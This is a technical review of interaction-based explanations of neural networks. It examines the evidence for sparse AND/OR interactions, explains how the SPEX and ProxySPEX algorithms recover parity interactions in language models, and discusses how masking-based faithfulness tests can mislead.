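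Zhang, Ren and Lou treat M alone as a practical indicator of sparsity, but the bound on the number of interactions is M divided by ηε, which is much larger. If an input has an average gap between its unmasked and fully masked outputs, and that gap is scaled to 1, M is at least 0.98 because the effects must add up to nearly the whole gap. With ε = 0.02 and the average η, the bound is then at least about 130 for a language model or 200 for an image network. Ten features have about 2,050 possible AND and OR effects, so the bound rules nothing out once M exceeds about 15 for language models or 10 for image networks.

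The actual counts are much lower. The experiments covered four image networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, language models of up to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and PointNet, a classifier of 3D shapes, on 100 motorbikes. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and changed little with model size. These measurements are therefore the main evidence for sparsity. The theorem adds a plausible explanation, that smooth averages don't require large order sums.

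### What an R² of 0.997 shows for ten features

Zhang, Ren and Lou then kept only the 100 largest effects for each input, added a constant, and compared this surrogate with the network on every mask. R² averaged 0.997 across models, so the typical error was about 5% of the standard deviation of the network's outputs across masks.

The surrogate has 100 terms and the table for each prompt or photograph has only 1,024 outputs, so some of this fit would be expected for any table. As a rough baseline, the best 100 parity terms would explain about 43% of the variance in a table of random numbers. The networks are clearly far more regular than random numbers, but 100 terms is also more than enough for all ten single features and all 45 pairs. A network whose output is roughly a sum of single-feature and pairwise effects would therefore get a high R² without any other special structure. An experimenter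 could test whether the AND-OR list captures more by comparing it with the best surrogate that uses only those 55 terms.

Ten features is also too few to show how the number of interactions grows. The measurements at n = 10 fit both a count that stays at 50 and one that grows with the fourth power of n. The difference matters greatly with hundreds of features, the scale the methods in the earlier sections are meant for. With ten features, an experimenter can run the network on all 1,024 masks and doesn't need a recovery method.

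The choice of features also affects the result. For language models, the researchers picked ten meaningful words or phrases by hand and never masked the rest of the prompt. If a chosen word interacts with a word that is never masked, the interaction appears as an effect of the chosen word alone, so the list looks shorter and simpler than it would with every word as a feature. For image networks, they divided an early layer's activations into 25 blocks and used the ten with the highest average activation. But they checked the two criteria on 13 features made by merging all 25 blocks, so the sparsity and the criteria meant to explain it were measured on different features.

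In 2024, Ren and colleagues enlarged the image patches in a digit classifier from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and the interactions stayed sparse. So patch size made little difference to sparsity in that network, but the number of patches was still small.

Researchers also choose the neutral value, and whether a network meets the criteria may depend on that choice. In the 2023 tests of whether networks encode concepts, Li and Zhang used the average value for tables and colour photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for 3D shapes. The 2026 experiments used one fixed vector to replace the activations of a masked image block and another to replace the embedding of a masked word.

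### Different lists for the same network

Chen and colleagues, from the same group, found that fitting the same network twice often gives different lists of interactions, which shouldn't happen if the interactions are the patterns the network uses. They fitted AND and OR effects to one BERT model and one film-review sentence from two starting points and kept the 100 largest effects each time. Only 21% of the interactions appeared in both lists. They write that matching every masked output is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness.

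The lists differ partly because AND and OR terms overlap. With two features, A + B is the same function as (A AND B) + (A OR B), since each sum equals 1 when the mask keeps one feature and 2 when it keeps both. The absolute effects also total 2 in each description, so l1 minimisation does not favour either one. The quantity that Chen and colleagues minimise is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The different lists, which they attribute to local minima, must therefore be equally good solutions, unless the optimiser stopped before reaching one.

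To address this, they fit several networks jointly. For each set of features, the new objective mainly penalises the largest effect found in any of the networks, so an interaction that appears in all of them adds little more to the penalty than one that appears in a single network. This yields more shared interactions, as intended, so the amount of sharing is no longer independent evidence that the networks work alike.

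Zhang, Ren and Lou use this procedure to compare Qwen2.5-7B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Phi-4 with a 14-billion-parameter one. They find that the models in each pair share most first- and second-order effects, and conclude that different networks converge on similar interactions. Some of that agreement may come from the fitting.

In their other, less favourable comparison, they trained two image networks with the same architecture on separate halves of one dataset. More than 70% of the first-order effect in one network was also present in the other, but only about a third of the sixth-order effect was. Across all orders, the networks shared 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect.

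Transfer between inputs looks stronger. For a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, Zhang and colleagues divided each of 50 faces into nine parts and collected the 100 interactions that were most often salient. This dictionary covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average face. For PointNet and the motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. However, a dictionary of 100 can hold all 90 AND and OR interactions of orders one and two among nine parts, so coverage would be high for any network that relies mainly on single parts and pairs, even if the pairs varied from face to face. The dictionary also seems to come from the same inputs it is scored on, which would raise the figures somewhat.

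In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether interactions transfer between prompt formats. They gave 50 language models the same multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Their features were the words of the question and its options, so the formatting was never masked. They counted an interaction as stable if it kept its sign and its size stayed between half and double the original. When changing the format also changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign and only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable. In the cases they plotted where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were still unstable.

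Interactions among few words were more stable than those among many, as in the comparisons by Zhang's group. Qin and colleagues interpret the instability as a hidden weakness of the language models. The extraction method could equally be the cause, because repeating the fit for the same model and sentence can change most of the interactions on the list. Running the fit twice on the same prompt would give the baseline needed to distinguish these explanations. The research comes from Tongji University, but it may not be independent of Zhang's group, because the name Wen Shen appears in both its author list and that of the 2024 theorem paper.

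### Interactions as a projection

The group now writes more cautiously about what the list of interactions represents. The 2024 paper describes interactions as primitive patterns that the network encodes. The 2026 paper still uses that phrase, but in its discussion section Zhang and colleagues write that their work "simply projects" the network's inference patterns "onto the space of interactions". They add that the result is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes, and that other representations are possible.

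This reply answers much of the objection about different lists, since two projections of the same function can differ without either being wrong. But it also means dropping the stronger claim, because every function has a projection onto AND and OR terms, and the projection's length depends on the terms, the features, the neutral value and the tolerance as well as on the network. The experiments show that the projection is usually short for about ten well-chosen features.

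A network can also be simple in ways that such a projection would not reveal. The 2025 position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* argues that deep networks succeed because most useful functions are built from a few smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few inputs. Parity has this structure, although it has no short list of AND effects.

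## SPEX and ProxySPEX on language models with hundreds of inputs

Zhang's group could run every mask because it used only about ten features. A film review can have hundreds of words, which makes it impossible to run every mask or list every candidate interaction. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues published in 2025, avoids having to do either. It looks for parity interactions because noise distorts them much less than AND effects. It chooses masks that add many coefficients together in a pattern that lets a decoder separate them later.

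### Making coefficients collide

The experimenter picks b masks at random and queries the model on all 2^b combinations of them. Combining two masks means keeping the features that exactly one of them keeps. A small transform of the 2^b outputs then gives 2^b sums, each the total of the parity coefficients in one bin. A set's bin depends on whether the set shares an odd or even number of features with each of the b masks.

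The three-feature example −A − 2B + 2C + 4AB has non-zero parity coefficients of 0.5 for the constant, −0.5 for A, −1 for C and 1 for AB. If one chosen mask keeps only A and the other keeps only C, their combinations keep nothing, A, C, and both A and C, with outputs of 0, −1, 2 and 1. Averaging these outputs with the signs for A gives (0 + 1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0.5. All four masks remove B, so they cannot separate A from AB, and the average is the sum of the two coefficients, −0.5 + 1.

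To find out which bins hold a single coefficient, the experimenter repeats the queries with B switched in every mask. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains B and leaves the others unchanged.

| Sets in the bin | Sum | Sum with B switched | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | the constant alone |
| A, AB | 0.5 | −1.5 | two coefficients |
| C, BC | −1 | −1 | C alone |
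| AC, ABC | 0 | 0 | nothing |

A second group of masks, built from B and C, separates A from AB. In that group, the bin for B and AB has a sum of 1, which becomes −1 when A is switched. The bin therefore holds a single coefficient whose set includes A, which must be AB. Subtracting AB from the second row of the table leaves −0.5 in both columns, which is the coefficient of A.

Cancellation is less of a problem here than in the search for AND effects. In the second group, the constant and A share a bin and add up to 0, but switching A changes the sum to 1, so the bin cannot be empty. With only three features, the method has used all eight masks and saved nothing, but it does save masks on longer inputs.

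### Decoding a set from its signs

With 100 features and b = 8, each of the 256 bins covers 2^92 possible sets. To identify the set of a coefficient that is alone in its bin, SPEX switches groups of features, because switching them one at a time would take 100 repeats. Switching a group reverses the coefficient's sign exactly when its set contains an odd number of features from that group, so each repeat gives one yes-or-no answer about the set.

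The groups come from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code that adds check bits to a message so that a receiver can work out which bits flipped in transmission. SPEX treats the features in the interaction as the flipped bits and the signs as the check bits. A standard decoding algorithm then computes the set of features without trying candidates. For 100 features and sets of up to five, the code uses 40 signs. That is fairly close to the minimum, since telling apart the 79 million such sets takes at least 27 yes-or-no answers.

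Real bins also contain many small coefficients, which make some signs wrong. Kang and colleagues prove that the decoder finds the right set if the number of features in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t, which they set to 5. The decoder is therefore guaranteed to recover a pair with up to three wrong signs, but a five-way interaction only if every sign is correct, and it can never return a set of six features.

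This favours low-order sets. Suppose the small coefficients act like independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation half the size of the lone coefficient. Each sign is then wrong about 2.3% of the time. Among 40 signs, the chance of at most three errors is 99%, but the chance of no errors is only 40%. SPEX reduces the effect of wrong signs by also trying alternative readings of the least certain ones.

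The full algorithm uses three independently chosen groups of 256 bins. It tries to decode every bin and accepts a set only if the set belongs in that bin and accounts for the bin's sums well enough. It then estimates the set's coefficient, subtracts it from the matching bin in each group, and tries the changed bins again. This procedure, called message passing, continues until no bin yields a new set.

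The number of masks is roughly C · 2^b · t · log₂ n, where C is the number of groups. For C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 100, that is 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64, or about 25,500. The experiments used more masks than this for inputs of this length, 31,488, because BCH codes come only in certain sizes and each group also needs one unswitched set of queries. SPEX chooses all the masks in advance, so the network can process them in parallel.

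### What the theorems cover

SPEX descends from algorithms that do have recovery guarantees. Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015), in *SPRIGHT*, prove that a method of this kind finds all K non-zero coefficients with a number of queries proportional to K·n. The chance of failure approaches zero as the problem grows. They make four assumptions:

- The interacting sets are a uniformly random choice from all 2^n sets.
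- K grows more slowly than 2^n, by at least a fixed power.
- All non-zero coefficients have the same size, although they say the proof extends to any finite list of possible values.
- The noise in each output is independent and normally distributed, with a fixed strength relative to the signal.

The first assumption is badly wrong for language models. A random subset of 100 features contains about 50 of them, and the chance that it contains five or fewer is about 6 in 10^23.

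*Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues, 2019) removes that assumption by using random masks. These masks spread the coefficients evenly over the bins, as random sets would, so any two different sets share a bin with probability 1/2^b. SPEX also chooses its masks this way. With 50 coefficients and 256 bins, a given coefficient has at most a 19% chance of colliding with another in one group, and at most a 0.7% chance of colliding in all three.

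When a function has exactly k non-zero coefficients of order at most d, Amrollahi and colleagues recover all of them with probability at least 9/10, using on the order of k·d·log n queries. A second theorem makes no assumptions about the function or the noise. It shows that somewhat more queries are enough to find a surrogate whose squared error is at most 1 + δ times that of the best surrogate with k terms of order at most d. If the best possible R² were 0.9 and δ were 0.1, this surrogate's R² would be at least 0.89.

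An explanation of a real network needs this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't show how good the best short surrogate is. The constants are also large. Amrollahi and colleagues identify a set by sorting the features into random buckets, and their proof for the exact case uses 1,024 buckets for sets of up to five features. With 100 features, this saves nothing over switching each feature separately.

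Neither theorem applies to SPEX as it stands. Kang and colleagues report that the original algorithm of Li and colleagues failed on every problem they tried. They modified it heavily and left theoretical analysis to future work. Their lemma covers one bin and does not give the number of signs that will be wrong in practice. The support for SPEX is therefore experimental and consists of its R² on 10,000 held-out masks per input.

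### Scores on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small classifier, scored the sentiment of 160 film reviews, and the features were words. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from HotpotQA and DROP, with 100 examples from each. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, while DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP.

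The comparison methods included LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values, which score single features, and several methods that fit every interaction up to a chosen order. Faith-Banzhaf, a regression on random masks, usually did best among the interaction methods.

| Task | Features | SPEX | Banzhaf values | Faith-Banzhaf, highest order run | Terms SPEX kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) | 209 |
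| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) | 150 |
| Reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | | 118 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | | 100 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) | 79 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) | 77 |
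| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | | 57 |

SPEX clearly outperforms single-feature scores on most inputs, and it still runs when a regression over all pairs would take too much computation. When that regression is feasible, it performs about as well as SPEX, and slightly better on HotpotQA. SPEX's R² scores are also far below the 0.997 that Zhang's group reported for ten features. On DROP, SPEX leaves between a third and a half of the variance unexplained.

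A low score can mean either that the network's coefficients are not sparse or that SPEX failed to find large ones. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, SPEX's failure to find large coefficients accounts for at least some of the loss, because a regression with terms of order three or less explained 5% more of the variance. On inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, a regression on single sentences and pairs also explained slightly more than SPEX. From 64 sentences upwards, the interaction regressions required too much computation to run, so there is no such comparison.

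HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's top ten interactions matched those labels better than the top ten from two third-order methods did. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

The second experiment used an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", while SHAP attributed the error to "trolley" alone. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up that replaced words with synonyms instead of masking them. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little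 difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

This is good evidence that the wording of the familiar puzzle misled the model, and it does not depend on artificial masked inputs. It is weaker evidence for a four-way interaction. Establishing one would require showing that replacing any three of the words has a different effect from replacing all four.

### ProxySPEX and hierarchical interactions

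Running a large model tens of thousands of times per input takes a lot of compute. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues also published in 2025, needs fewer runs because it assumes that a strong interaction among several inputs usually comes with strong interactions among some of the same inputs. It runs the network on random masks, fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, and extracts the trees' parity coefficients.

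A decision tree splits the masks on one feature at a time, each time choosing the split that most reduces the squared error. The first split on a feature reduces the mean squared error by the square of that feature's own parity coefficient. In the three-feature example, these reductions are 0.25 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so the tree splits on C and then on A. Once A is fixed, the AB term becomes a coefficient of +1 or −1 for B, so splitting on B reduces the error by 1 and reveals the AB interaction. If A's coefficient had also been 0, splitting on A or B alone would not have reduced the error, and the early splits would have given no sign of AB.

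Gradient boosting adds up many such trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the previous ones. A recursive rule converts each tree exactly into parity coefficients. A large collection of trees can produce a huge number of coefficients, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and sometimes refits their values by regression. On film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients scored as well as the full set.

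Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n·log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for n = 100 features. They used reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and image captions. For the image captions, the features were 48 image patches plus the words of the caption. The paper is inconsistent about which Llama model answered the questions. The main text names two 8-billion-parameter models, while the appendix names a 3-billion-parameter one.

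On reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the masks. Fitting the trees takes time, so the overall speed-up was smaller, about threefold for reviews and fivefold for captions. ProxySPEX also scored higher than LASSO, a sparse regression on single features, and its lead grew with the number of masks. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets.

### How strong the evidence for hierarchy is

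To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues list the feature sets with the k largest parity coefficients and calculate, for each set, the fraction of its subsets with one feature fewer that are also on the list. The direct subset rate is the average of these fractions. If the list contains the constant, A, B and AC, the first three count as 1 and AC counts as ½, because A is on the list but C is not, so the rate is 7/8. In 20 samples from the review and caption tasks, the rate was consistently above 80%.

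That figure overstates how complete the list is, because each single feature counts as 1 as long as the constant is on the list. A list with the constant, 69 single features and 30 pairs has a rate of 85% even if only one member of each pair is also listed as a single feature. A more informative measure is the share of sets that can be built up one feature at a time without leaving the list, which is the property that greedy trees need. This share was nearly 100%. The strictest measure, which requires every subset of a set to be on the list, was lower and fell as the list grew.

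All three measures describe surrogates that SPEX had already fitted, not the networks themselves. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on each sample until R² exceeded 0.9, so any input that never reached 0.9 would be missing from the measurement. In the original experiments, reviews of 256 to 511 words averaged an R² of only 0.76, so this threshold may favour inputs with unusually simple structure. Butler and colleagues also did not measure the rate on HotpotQA or DROP, where SPEX's scores were lowest.

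SPEX's decoder could also raise the rate, because it tolerates fewer wrong signs for larger sets and so is more likely to miss an isolated five-way interaction than a pair. These surrogates leave up to 10% of the variance unexplained, and some of that could come from interactions with no large subsets.

ProxySPEX's scores on fresh masks provide separate evidence, because they don't depend on SPEX. Trees did poorly on a synthetic function made of ten random five-way parity terms with no smaller terms, so their success on language models suggests that much of what they explain there is hierarchical. We can infer little about the variance they miss, because a greedy tree would probably overlook even a large non-hierarchical interaction.

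### Pruning attention heads

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of three layers, from the start, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads per group. For each set of heads, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history with all other heads in the group turned off. After 5,000 random trials per group, they used each surrogate to find the best set of heads of a given size and tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions.

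At every size tested and in all three groups, the sets chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by LASSO or the best of 5,000 random sets. Butler, Kang and colleagues also report in their 2026 article that pruning could improve on the full model. With 111 questions, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the consistent ordering.

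Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently. Interactions grew in the later layers, mainly among heads in the same layer. This experiment tests the surrogate on sets of heads chosen for their high predicted scores, which is a harder test than predicting random sets.

### Later methods and theory

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) criticises ProxySPEX on two grounds. Extracting parity coefficients can take time exponential in the depth of the trees, so ProxySPEX has to discard terms. Even with exact extraction, the result describes the trees and not the network. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction values directly from the trees' leaves in polynomial time. It can then estimate the interactions in the trees' remaining errors and add them as a correction.

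They prove a bound on the variance of that correction for Shapley interactions, which average a set's joint effect over the settings of the other features. For a set of k ≥ 2 of the n features, the bound is proportional to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. With 100 features and 5,000 masks, this ratio is 0.02 for pairs and 2 for triples. They therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when masks greatly outnumber n^(k−1). The proof assumes masks drawn independently of the trees, but in practice ProxySHAP reuses the masks the trees were trained on.

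Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. For most datasets, the researchers compared estimated interactions with exact values, which tests recovery more directly than R² on fresh masks. For general models, they could calculate exact values only up to 25 features. For many larger inputs, the explained model was itself a collection of trees, which could favour a tree-based method. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model, including CLIP, which matches images with text. With 60 to 72 features, the uncorrected version worked best there.

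Researchers have also begun to use SPEX outside language. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) applied it with a budget of 100,000 and found that relatively few coefficients, mostly low-order, gave a high R². The experiment capped interactions at order five, so it could not find larger ones, but the high R² limits how much variance they could explain.

*Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) studies the related problem of how many queries are needed to bound the largest error over all masks, including the original, unmasked input. It does not analyse SPEX's decoder. For sparse functions without noise, it relies on Haviv and Regev's theorem, so it shows that the queried outputs determine the function but gives no fast way to find it.

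## Masking tests of whether an explanation is faithful

Most explanations of neural networks have no theorem proving them faithful, and even for SPEX the evidence comes from tests. These tests mask parts of the input and compare the network's response with what the explanation implies. They differ in the masks they use and the parts of the explanation they check, so which of two explanations scores better can depend on the test.

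### Five kinds of test on one example

The three-feature function −A − 2B + 2C + 4AB outputs 3 on the full input. One explanation is its Shapley values, which are 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. Another is its leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output falls when the mask removes each feature alone. Removing A, B or C lowers the output from 3 to 0, 1 or 1 respectively, so the scores are 3, 2 and 2.

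*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests for image classifiers. Deletion removes features one at a time, most important first, and plots the output. A good explanation should make the output drop quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a masked input and restores features in the same order, and a larger area is better. The Shapley ranking is C, A, B, so deletion gives outputs of 3, 1, −2 and 0. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and straight lines join the points, the area is 0.17. Leave-one-out ranks A first and ties B and C. If C is removed second, the outputs are 3, 0, −2 and 0, and the area is −0.17.

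*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses two simpler measures. Comprehensiveness is the model's full score minus its score after the explanation's words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the full score minus the score with only those words kept, and lower is better. For explanations that rank every word, the benchmark averages each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. In the example, the top feature alone shows the difference.

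The fifth test, used for SPEX, checks how well an explanation predicts the model's output when some features are masked. The Shapley explanation predicts this output by adding the values of the kept features, while leave-one-out subtracts the scores of the removed features from 3.

| Test | Better | Shapley values | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | lower | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Insertion area | higher | 1.5 | 0.5 |
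| Comprehensiveness, top feature | higher | 2 | 3 |
| Sufficiency, top feature | lower | 1 | 4 |
| R² over all eight masks | higher | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Mean squared error, masks that remove at most one feature | lower | 2 | 0 |

Leave-one-out and Shapley values each score better in three of the six comparisons. Leave-one-out does well near the full input, where deletion and comprehensiveness begin. Shapley values do better near the empty mask, where insertion begins and where sufficiency is measured when the explanation is short. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for images: focused maps scored better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. The paper favors deletion because the first masked images stay close to the original.

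Deletion and insertion also use only the ranking of an explanation's scores and ignore their values, as *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) points out. If leave-one-out's tie is broken in favor of B instead of C, its deletion area rises from −0.17 to 1.17 and it loses the deletion test, although the explanation has not changed. Conversely, subtracting 1 from every Shapley prediction raises R² from 0.11 to 0.56 without changing the ranking.

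Researchers still rely on these tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses deletion-style curves to support its claim of better explanations for Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts sufficiency and comprehensiveness to generated text, but it measures how much of the original answer remains, so higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness are better, the reverse of the usual convention.

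### What a held-out test proves

The prediction test is the only one of the five with a simple statistical guarantee. Suppose the error on each mask lies between 0 and 1, as the squared difference between two probabilities does. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average error over m independent random masks differs from the true average by t or more with probability at most

2 · exp(−2mt²).

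Setting this to 0.05 with m = 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or 0.0136. If the measured mean squared error is 0.030, the true average over all masks is between 0.016 and 0.044 with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many masks.

The formula doesn't include sparsity or the number of features, so 10,000 masks give the same margin for 20 words as for 2,000. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses the same inequality for its own measures of faithfulness. Estimating them to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

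The experimenter must choose the surrogate before drawing the masks. Picking the best of 100 surrogates on the same 10,000 masks widens the margin to 0.020. The errors must also have a known limit, so the experimenter again has to clip log-odds first.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the errors, so its bound is loose when the errors are small. With a measured error of 0.002 and an output variance of 0.02, R² appears to be 0.9, but the Hoeffding interval allows values as low as 0.22. Counting the masks whose error exceeds a chosen tolerance can be more informative. If none of 10,000 masks exceeds it, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of all masks do.

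A summary can therefore take little computation to check even when it is hard to find. Identifying an unknown ten-feature parity from noisy random masks may require trying trillions of sets, but checking a proposed set takes only 100 fresh masks. With 10% noise, the right set predicts 90% of the outputs and a wrong one about 50%, so a test with a pass mark of 70% errs less than once in 2,900 tries.

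Masking tests require running the network on chosen masks. Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studies auditors who see only a provider's decisions and the explanation attached to each. In high dimensions, these auditors may need an enormous number of queries to detect made-up explanations, particularly when each explanation covers only a small region. Dasgupta and colleagues likewise prove that verification fails if explanations do not compress. If every input has its own explanation, there is no second input on which to test it. A surrogate for masked outputs avoids this problem because one formula predicts the output for all 2^n masks.

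### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers the average and gives little information about the worst case. With 100 features, 0.03% of the masks is still about 4 × 10^26 masks. The original prompt could be one of them, as in the earlier example of 20 words that matter only together.

It also covers only the mask distribution that the experimenter sampled. In the last two rows of the table, leave-one-out is perfect on masks that remove at most one feature and worse than a constant guess on uniformly random ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a general version of the test, called infidelity, which is the mean squared error in predicting how the output changes under a chosen distribution of perturbations. For each distribution, a least-squares formula gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity, so the choice of distribution largely determines which attribution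 scores best.

The interval also doesn't cover small changes to a natural input, such as a slightly higher income on a loan application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular explanations may give no information about the effects of such changes. The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, have both properties.

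The theorem also needs two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, with some baseline values outside the neighbourhood of interest. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Under these conditions, take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". The theorem states that

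specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for models of each kind. A coin flip does equally well.

Even with one feature, an attribution that satisfies completeness can fail to show whether increasing the feature would raise the output. Suppose the baseline is −1, the input is 0, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model's output is still rising at 0, while the second's peaked earlier and is falling. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both. The general proof builds such pairs for any two local behaviours.

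This is a worst-case result over a large class of models, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

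The theorem does not contradict the held-out interval, because a feature that is either kept or masked has no small neighbourhood. A surrogate can predict masked outputs well, but it cannot be assumed to predict anything else. For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If the output cannot change faster than the input, five random queries are enough to detect, with 92% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. Detecting this for ten features changed together takes roughly 20,000 queries.

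### Whether masked inputs are a fair test

A more basic objection is that masked text may be unlike anything the network was trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a network's response to such text partly reflects accidents of training, while people take the explanation to describe what the network learned from its data. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed a similar problem with images. Restoring an oval patch on a blank canvas can lead a classifier to predict a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image instead.

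*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) measured the problem directly. A classifier that receives fully masked text has no information about the content, so it should do about as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, so the masks themselves were causing wrong answers.

The result of a masking test also depends on how words are removed. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model scores 0.78 for positive sentiment, against 0.50 for empty text. Deleting everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so those words keep 79% of the full text's gain over empty text. Replacing the other words with random words from other reviews gives 0.61, or 39% of the gain.

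They then tested seven language models on four tasks. Each explanation was the top 20% of words, and its score was how often it beat 50 random sets of the same size. The largest gap between deletion and replacement was for Llama 3.2 on a logical inference task, where attention-based explanations beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The choice of method changed the verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons, and on short texts the typical gap was only a few percentage points. In 18 of 56 deletion experiments, the explanation beat the random sets less than half the time, although some of these were near-ties at about 49%. A raw comprehensiveness score would not show this, because removing almost any words from a text lowers the model's prediction score.

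Scores can also improve while the explanations stay the same. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) changed how classifiers responded to masked text without changing their predictions or explanations on the original test inputs. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention on film reviews, and from 0.03 to 0.73 for Integrated Gradients on yes-or-no questions. Even randomly chosen words reached 0.65 on the reviews, above the 0.38 that the best method scored before the change. A held-out test on masked outputs has the same weakness, since a network could behave simply on masked inputs but not on real ones.

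*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a language model may answer from stored knowledge when the relevant passage is missing, so its output hardly changes. This is a problem for someone who wants to know how the model reasons, but less so for a list of interactions, in which the passage should have a small effect if the output doesn't depend on it.

### Training the network on masked inputs

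One remedy is to train the model on masked inputs so that they are no longer unusual for it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* added randomly masked examples to fine-tuning, which then took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Accuracy on normal text did not fall, and performance on fully masked text reached the expected baseline. However, this fine-tuning produces a different network, so it cannot make masking tests valid for a model already in use.

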